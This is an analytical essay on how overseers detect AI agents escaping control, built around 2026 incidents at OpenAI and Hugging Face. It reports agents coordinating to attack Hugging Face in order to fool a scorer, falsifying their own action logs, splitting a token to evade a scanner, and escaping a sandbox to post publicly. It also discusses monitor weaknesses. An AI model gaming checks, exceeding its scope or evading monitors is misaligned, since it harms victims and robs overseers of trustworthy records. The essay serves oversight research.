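An outsider with Hugging Face's logs could have counted the intruder's actions. But someone had to read OpenAI's transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, to find out how many agents were involved and why they acted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the contents of about 1,300 of these transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

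OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its ExploitGym tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, more than 90% quickly took part.

One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work the coordinator had originally handed out. An outsider could easily have imagined a single program under one person's command instead.

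The transcripts also gave evidence of motive. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't allow an attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An auditor with limited time could sensibly start with the tasks that seem impossible.

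Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the other agents cheat.

OpenAI's report emphasizes agents' search for the solutions more. The difference matters for prevention because a developer could deal with agents that are looking for answers by keeping the answers off the internet. If the agents are mainly trying to deceive whatever is checking their work, they will have the same reason to misbehave in the next test, whether or not the answers are online.

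Most of this evidence came from records rather than from testing a model, so it counts mainly as a non-model signal. But it depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on the assumption that the agents' written reasoning reflected why they acted.

OpenAI originally planned to let the investigators in for two days. It invited them back twice, partly to provide a fuller set of transcripts, and they spent six days there in total. The extra time let them correct at least one mistake. They had taken the label "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They still had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

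They did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so they did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

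Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, pointed out that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to keep its access. The investigators acknowledge they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

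By contrast, the researchers who found the wiki didn't depend on any company's goodwill, and they published the data they had collected. But they could learn what the agents were trying to do only from the posts. An overseer with legal power to demand transcripts could have had both independence and access, but neither group had that power.

### How much the year proves

These incidents are some good evidence that overseers can rely on outside signals. Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, even though OpenAI owned the models and was testing them at the time. Four people with no special access then made public an incident that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Hugging Face's disclosure probably also led to some of the later discoveries, since OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their records afterwards. Nobody had to interpret a model's internals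 to discover any of these incidents.

The evidence against relying on these signals is at least as strong. None of them prevented the incident it revealed. Even in the fastest case, the agents' activity at Hugging Face had ended by the time anyone outside the two companies knew about it. A lag of five days, or even 84, may be tolerable when a company can replace the stolen credentials, but not when agents have copied their own weights to a server nobody can find.

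The two outside discoveries were also partly luck. Hugging Face has unusually good monitoring for a victim because it is an AI company. Australia's government apparently learned of the incident involving its Medicare portal from OpenAI, and a much smaller organisation would be even less likely to notice an intruder that worked for a few hours and left.

The agents also hid their origins poorly. The agents on the wiki discussed ways to avoid detection while signing their messages with OpenAI's name. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept stolen credentials in an account that both companies' investigators came across.

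There are signs that this could change. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

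In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. This is reassuring about those agents' aims, but some had already learned to falsify records and hadn't tried it on investigators. If later agents did try, an overseer would have less reason to trust the developer's transcripts. The victim's own logs would be harder to falsify because the agents would have to break into a second company's systems, but the agents in this incident had already broken into another company's systems.

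Incidents that left no trace can't appear in the table. According to KPBS, California says OpenAI's count of more than 80 lost agents exceeds what the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The Hugging Face intrusion, the wiki, the Australian portal and the six reports OpenAI published in September add up to at most nine incidents. If all nine are among the 80, people outside the company know about roughly one in nine. Many of the others may have been minor, or confined to OpenAI's own systems, where no outsider could have seen them. Comparing the company's list with an outside list, as biologists compare two catches to estimate a fish population, wouldn't reveal incidents that neither side could notice.

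The 2026 discoveries don't show that agents usually give themselves away, because careful agents would be missing from the evidence however common they were. The discoveries do show that victims' logs and public posts can expose careless agents, and that a developer may have the relevant evidence for weeks without understanding it. Overseers therefore have good reason to collect reports from website owners and victims.

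Researchers could measure how much finding agents through public traces depends on the agents' carelessness. A developer could have its agents leave harmless messages on several hundred websites whose owners had agreed to take part. The agents would sign a third of the messages with the developer's name, leave a third unsigned, and disguise the rest as ordinary spam. Volunteers like the Swarmchasers would then try to find the messages and say whose they were, without knowing how many there were. If they found most of the signed messages and almost none of the disguised ones, an overseer would know that public traces mainly help find agents that aren't trying to hide.

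## Can watching AI in use replace testing it beforehand?

A website owner or a victim sees only the traces an AI agent leaves on their system, but the company that runs the agent can record everything it does, often including the reasoning it writes as it works. Deployment monitoring relies mostly on these records. Its supporters say that real use is the only realistic test of a model, because no laboratory can imitate millions of people with their own tools and problems. Critics reply that people are already exposed to the danger by the time monitoring begins.

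### What happens to a suspicious session

Suppose someone steals an employee's password and asks the company's AI coding agent to find machines on the network with unpatched flaws. The agent's developer logs the request, the commands the agent runs and any reasoning it writes. A classifier scores the session and flags it. A reviewer at the developer then reads it and tries to judge whether the user is a criminal or a security engineer doing a routine check. If the user seems to be a criminal, the developer may close the account and warn the company. It may also report the case to an overseer, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

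The overseer therefore hears only about sessions that the developer logged, the classifier flagged, the reviewer understood and the company decided to report. Other people see parts of what happened that these reports leave out.

| Observer | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations, agents' actions and written reasoning, patterns across accounts | What people do with the answers; sessions it has agreed not to keep |
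| Cloud provider | Who is renting chips, how many and for how long | What the sessions contain, unless it serves the model itself |
| Business customer | What the agent did in the company's own systems | Whether other customers have the same problem |
| Public | Results, such as spam, damage or odd posts | Which model was responsible; anything that left no public trace |

If a business buys a model through a cloud provider, the developer may see much less than the table suggests, depending on the contract.

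### What developers do now

Anthropic has a system for studying how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts see only the groups and their sizes.

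For safety work, Anthropic drops some of these protections so that a few authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged each one separately would have had nothing to flag. Staff concluded from the group that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

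Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's ordinary classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic prohibits. The researchers identified these mistakes by comparing the classifiers' results with another model's judgments, so some of the mistakes may have been that model's.

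In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with this tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The finding helps an overseer judge how much harm an unreliable model could do, and testing the model would not have revealed how people use it.

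The researchers received only categories and percentages, so they couldn't check them against the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude's descriptions of a group sometimes reflect the worst interpretation. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one every time. Anthropic discarded all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. It also left out business customers' data and made the final decision about what to share.

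Privacy is a good reason not to hand over the conversations themselves, and even summaries may not be safe. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London failed to identify any users from the data Anthropic released. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that Clio's protections are still inadequate and that this audit did not show that they were adequate.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal use of a model that can work alone for a very long time. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. When a scanner spotted and blocked an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. A monitor that checked each action separately could easily have missed this. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows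 the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated this miss as more severe.

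OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger system that the company introduced after the attack on Hugging Face. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary seems to be at risk, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Since the classifiers read the model's internals, only the later steps use signals from outside the model.

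Developers also publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. These can show how some criminals used a model, but not how many others did so unnoticed.

### What an outsider could check

An overseer can't currently verify most of this. The victim of an attack may be able to confirm one case in a threat report, and anyone can download the summaries from Anthropic's pilot. But an overseer mostly has to trust the developer about what a monitor covers and how much it catches.

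An auditor could check the monitor's coverage without reading any conversations. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, so every such session that a customer paid for should have a matching entry in the monitor's records. Timestamps would also show how often staff met the 30-minute limits.

The catch rate is harder to check. An overseer could open ordinary accounts, send a few hundred requests of the kind the developer has promised to act against, and count how many accounts the developer suspends. The developer would have to agree beforehand not to treat the overseer as a criminal, but its monitoring staff should not know which accounts are the overseer's. This would test the monitor rather than the model, and would work best for misuse that the overseer already knows how to imitate.

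### A million false alarms

Even an excellent classifier will mostly raise false alarms if the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 out of a billion sessions with a model are seriously harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise 99 true alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

The classifier's likelihood ratio is 990 (99 ÷ 0.1), which is far better than most evidence about AI. But the odds that a session is harmful start at one in ten million, so an alarm raises them to only about one in 10,000. Reviewing every alarm, at five minutes each, would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 46 years of one person's full-time work.

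A developer can put a slower, more thorough filter behind the classifier. If the filter keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 89 true alarms and 10,000 false ones remain. About one in 113 alarms is now real, and reviewers could read them all in around 840 hours.

The second filter reads only a million sessions, so even if it costs 100 times as much per session as the classifier, it raises the total cost by only a tenth. But it dismisses about ten harmful sessions that the classifier caught, which raises the number missed from one to about 11. The filter also takes time to run, and an agent may keep working in the meantime.

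The calculation depends on the two filters making different mistakes. If both are language models that mistake Dungeons & Dragons games for plans for a real attack, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

Monitoring systems vary widely in how much computing power they need. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a billion would cost about $490,000. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That system probably needs more computing power than Clio because it checks every token and investigates long sequences of actions, whereas Clio mostly needs a short summary of each conversation.

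Looking at accounts instead of single sessions can help a great deal. Suppose every account has ten sessions, and the 100 harmful sessions all belong to ten criminals. If staff review only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly catch all ten criminals. Of the 100 million innocent accounts, only about 12 would reach three flags by chance.

In practice there would be many more than 12, because false alarms cluster among certain users. A security engineer or a Dungeons & Dragons player may set off the classifier every day. A criminal can also use ten accounts once each. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

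Monitoring works much better for common faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in about 35 of every 100,000 responses. At that rate, about one in four of the same classifier's alarms would be real. A monitor that is nearly useless for finding a rare catastrophe could therefore still give an overseer a good estimate of how often a model misleads people in small ways.

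### Where nobody outside is watching

An overseer learns even less about internal deployment, where a developer uses its own models inside the company. The risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires don't have to include logs or alarms. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote partly to comply with that law, includes risk assessments of internal models only "in some cases", where the danger comes from a model getting around oversight.

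OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it had not previously monitored all the training runs and other sessions in which its models had access to tools. An overseer could at least require developers to say what share of internal sessions they monitor, how many alarms they investigate and how long that takes. These figures would reveal few commercial secrets, and an auditor could check them against the logs.

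The developer of an open-weight model has no logs to share. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove any monitor and ignore any request to stop. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its own customers, but a careful criminal could avoid this by running the model on private hardware.

Testing before release is more important for an open-weight model than for one the developer hosts. The developer of a hosted model can fix a filter or close an account after discovering a problem, but it can't recall weights it has published. The remaining defences are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor favour, at the places an attacker would target.

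### When the reasoning becomes less useful

Written reasoning helps a monitor because an agent's actions can be ambiguous. The model that split an access token into pieces wrote that it was doing so to get around the scanner. Without that explanation, a reviewer might have mistaken the code for clumsy programming.

In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor and colleagues at AISI call a model's written reasoning the most informative signal that monitors currently have. They describe watching actions alone as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Quietly weakening a safety experiment may be harder to recognize as harmful than deleting a database without permission.

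OpenAI reports that reasoning became less useful for monitoring in Astra, which was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI also says that these findings come largely from tests in which it asked for evasion, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI has found no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

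Those are reasonable qualifications, but the number of alarms would fall whether misbehaviour became rarer or the monitor became worse at detecting it. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, said he was deeply worried by the trend and that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

Developers could also damage this signal by accident. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded some models' reasoning during training, despite its policy against this. It saw no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, but expects that enough such pressure would have that effect. An overseer could ask about this in an audit, since training records should show what the developer rewarded.

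### Realism against exposure

The strange behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model is some of the best evidence that developers can learn from watching AI in use. OpenAI tested the model before letting staff use it, but the tests missed failures that appeared in real work. Models can also easily recognise standard tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classed almost all traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

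Critics also have a good example in the same model. OpenAI set it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on the company's Slack. The challenge's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it. This did little harm, but if the model had posted a stolen password or a recipe for a pathogen, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

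OpenAI's newer rules might also let an agent continue for about an hour after the monitor notices something, if staff use both 30-minute periods. Stopping an agent within an hour is useful when it is slowly working through a company's files, but much less useful if it needs only a few minutes to copy its weights.

OpenAI's answer is to begin with limited use under close monitoring. This is sensible, but it mainly reveals common failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a trial of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. A full release with a billion conversations would include it about 100 times.

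Monitoring can replace some tests of a hosted model when the fault is common and the harm is reversible. It is a poor substitute when a single failure could cause irreversible harm, or when the developer is about to publish the weights.

### Did the tests see it coming?

The best evidence on the wider dispute would come from comparing harms that people first caught in use with harms that tests had predicted. OpenAI has made a partial start. Williams and colleagues had a new model rewrite the last answer in real conversations, as OpenAI later did with Astra. They counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the new answers, used the counts to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, and checked the forecasts against real use after its release.

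They correctly predicted whether forbidden content would become more or less frequent in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half between releases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But overall they did no better than they would have by assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. They also expected the new model to misuse the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the real rate.

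This method is a test, but it depends on records of earlier use, so the two approaches overlap. Outsiders can try it with public conversations, although OpenAI found that using them increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The main study also left out business customers and coding agents. The same automated graders judged both the forecasts and the real conversations, so any harm they couldn't detect would be missing from both.

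Developers can also turn incidents into tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra did attack outside targets in AISI's simulated hacking exercise. Passing a test based on a past incident is good evidence that the developer has fixed something, but weaker evidence about whether another incident will happen.

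To compare testing with monitoring fully, an overseer would need developers' predictions before each release. Six months later, the overseer could list the serious harms and record whether developers had predicted each one from tests, who noticed it first, and how much damage had happened by then. The overseer would also have to count the harms that developers prevented because of test results. If tests had missed most of the serious harms but monitors had caught them while they were still small, limited release under monitoring would deserve more weight than it gets now.

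## What a developer's conduct reveals

An overseer gets most of its logs, test results and incident counts from the developer, so it has to decide how much to trust them. The company's conduct can help it decide. Managers and engineers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they act on that knowledge. If a company suddenly cancels a model, its staff have probably learned something about it, even if they don't say what.

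### When an act is worth more than a statement

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can reveal what somebody knows. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but it can see a degree. Even if the applicant learned nothing useful at university, the degree is evidence of ability, provided that less able people find studying too hard to be worthwhile. An act works as a signal only if it is a greater burden to someone who is bluffing than to someone who isn't.

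The same reasoning applies to developers. Let B be what a company gains if people believe it is careful. An act separates careful companies from careless ones if

cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company.

Suppose a developer considers promising to hold back any model that fails its safety tests, and holding back a model costs $400 million. A careful company expects one model in ten to fail, so the promise costs it an average of $40 million per model. A careless company expects half its models to fail, so the same promise costs it $200 million. If the promise brings in $100 million of business and goodwill, only the careful company gains by making it. (All these figures are invented.)

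This works only if the promise is hard to escape. If a company can drop it when a model fails and lose only $20 million of goodwill, the promise costs the careless company $10 million on average, so that company will promise as readily as the careful one.

General statements of concern take almost no effort to make. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a voluntary accord on "robust internal controls" at the White House, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Since all six companies signed, the signatures can't help an overseer tell a careful company from a careless one.

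### The model OpenAI didn't release

The day before, OpenAI had said it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and obedience (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

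OpenAI appears to have made a sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On the eve of its annual developer conference, it gave up a nearly finished product and told the public that the model was more deceptive than the one before it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

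There are other explanations, though. OpenAI may have given up fairly little by cancelling the model, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. By December AISI had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had lost some time but was still improving the series. OpenAI was also under pressure because California's attorney general was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

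The most awkward explanation is that OpenAI held the model back for commercial reasons. A business doesn't want an agent that ignores its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same. Suppose a careful company would cancel a model with these test results nine times in ten, and a careless one, in OpenAI's position that September, six times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. An overseer who had thought OpenAI equally likely to be careful or careless would now put the chance that it was careful at 60%.

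The overseer could learn more from the pass marks. The Free Press Journal says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that nobody has named them. If OpenAI had written down the pass marks before the tests and kept to them, the cancellation would be better evidence than if staff had chosen them afterwards. Jain also said the bar is particularly high for models released to users. A cancelled release therefore shows little about how OpenAI treats models it uses internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

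### Promises kept and withdrawn

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, although OpenAI says it would announce any adjustment publicly.

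The charitable reading of these changes is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and that openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than breaking it. Dario Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down fits this reading, though he gave up little by making it. The less charitable reading is that the pledge was easy to keep while no model was likely to trigger it, and that Anthropic dropped it as keeping it began to require real sacrifice. Either way, the original pledge now looks like weaker evidence than it did when Anthropic made it.

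Most safety frameworks leave their developers plenty of room to change course. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to decisions as large as pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. Some commitments weakened between versions, and without a record of what changed and why, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had learned something or just wanted fewer constraints.

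A notice period would help. If a developer had to announce a weakened commitment six months before it took effect, it could not escape its promise on the day a model failed, and the careless company in the example would again face close to the full $200 million. Fines are less likely to have this effect. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which is 0.25% of the $400 million in the example. Stelling and colleagues also say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

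Promises with numbers are the easiest to check. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot it was not supposed to have access to. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. The alert came within the 30 minutes that OpenAI now aims for. If OpenAI considered the breach critical and its current limits already applied, staff missed the further 30-minute limit for responding to critical breaches. OpenAI then halted other training and testing of its most capable models with tools. That was probably expensive, and it is better evidence of concern than the accord its president signed nine days later.

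### How soon a company tells people

According to Reuters, OpenAI and other developers have often taken weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out, and have sometimes done so only after independent researchers had found out. A disclosure reveals more about the company if nobody else was about to make it. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki with messages after four researchers had already made this public. Its publication of six incidents with its new framework in September is better evidence of candour, because outsiders might never have learned of some of them.

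Around the start of October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026) about unauthorised access connected with its systems, though a notice doesn't always mean that an agent saw anything confidential. The number of organisations notified can't be compared directly with the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI later reported to California, because one incident may affect several organisations.

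An overseer can encourage disclosure by assuming the worst about developers that don't answer its questions. Suppose a regulator asks developers how often they lost control of an agent last year, and announces that it will treat a refusal as a report of 200 incidents. A developer with 80 incidents then does better by answering. This works only if the regulator can punish false answers and the developers have looked for incidents.

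At present, companies may well have an incentive not to look for problems, because California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. A rival that had never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose. Four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November, and so avoided singling out the company that had disclosed the most. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that AI agents, among other things, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. No court has tested these claims.

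### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to METR was part of his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his account of the dismissal. He says a manager told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that developers are losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

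Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He was working with other companies on preserving that same ability to monitor models, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that all three researchers also deny being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns.

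OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement, which also praises the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.

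All the public facts in this dispute fit both a company protecting real secrets and a company silencing its critics. OpenAI's similar conduct in the past does little to show which is right. In April 2024 it reportedly dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, including Leopold Aschenbrenner of its team for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would probably make up a large share of leak cases even at a company that treated everyone fairly.

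Korbak made one prediction that outsiders could check. He worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. He was at least partly wrong, because OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though for narrower access than METR had proposed.

The best evidence would be the messages. METR presumably has its side of the correspondence with Korbak. An arbitrator acceptable to both parties could read it, along with OpenAI's investigation, and check whether the company had punished similar breaches by employees who hadn't criticised it.

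Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking. In the earlier example with invented figures, safety staff complained at 60% of companies with a serious problem and 10% of those without one. Suppose fear halves both rates, to 30% and 5%. A complaint would still be equally strong evidence of a problem, because the ratio between the rates is still 6, but silence would be weaker evidence that there isn't one. Of the 1,000 systems, about 938 would have no complaint, and 35 of those would have a serious problem. That is 3.7%, up from 2.3% before the rates halved. If fear mostly silences people at the worst companies, the ratio would fall too, making a complaint weaker evidence of a problem.

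### Resignations and open letters

An employee who resigns gives up a salary and often shares in the company, so a resignation over safety is harder to dismiss than a complaint. Geo News reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, left in September and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Still, people leave jobs for several reasons at once, and a well-paid researcher may easily find another job. A resignation is most useful to an overseer if the person describes a specific decision or document that someone can check.

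Signing an open letter is less risky, particularly when many colleagues sign. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports her guess that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies. The petition is good evidence that worry is widespread among people who know the technology. But the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for a slower pace that month, so signing probably took little courage at those companies. It would be more useful to know the share of staff who signed at each company, and whether safety teams signed more often than sales teams.

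One employee's dissent can reveal more. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed campaign groups that had criticised its restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that helped draft SB 53, said OpenAI had demanded his communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, and called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk and meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the tactic "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed with OpenAI that Musk was out to get the company, which makes his criticism more credible.

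### What the law does for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws try to reduce the risk to insiders who speak up. If anyone could complain without risk, an overseer would receive more complaints but should treat each one as weaker evidence. The laws are probably still worth having, because an overseer can investigate a weak complaint that it might otherwise never have received.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers, large and small, from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or using contracts to prevent them from reporting it. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

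However, the law protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have no protection. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company broke the law or that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits catastrophic risks to harms such as more than 50 deaths, so a researcher who fears that monitoring is getting gradually worse might not meet that test. The employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. METR is none of these, so the law would not seem to protect a conversation with its staff.

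Whistleblower protection also comes late. A fired employee who has lost access to the files may need years to win a case, especially if nobody put the reasons for the dismissal in writing. Employees can report only what they know, so if a model has misled its developer, there may be nobody to blow the whistle.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, partly on the grounds that its behaviour did not match its promises. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out safeguards and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. According to NPR,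 OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This supports part of the complaint but does not establish that OpenAI misled anyone, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI says in its technical report that an alarm from its own monitoring alerted it, so at least this detail needs checking.

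Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena around the end of September, and OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. Bonta alleges that by November the company had handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. He also points to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

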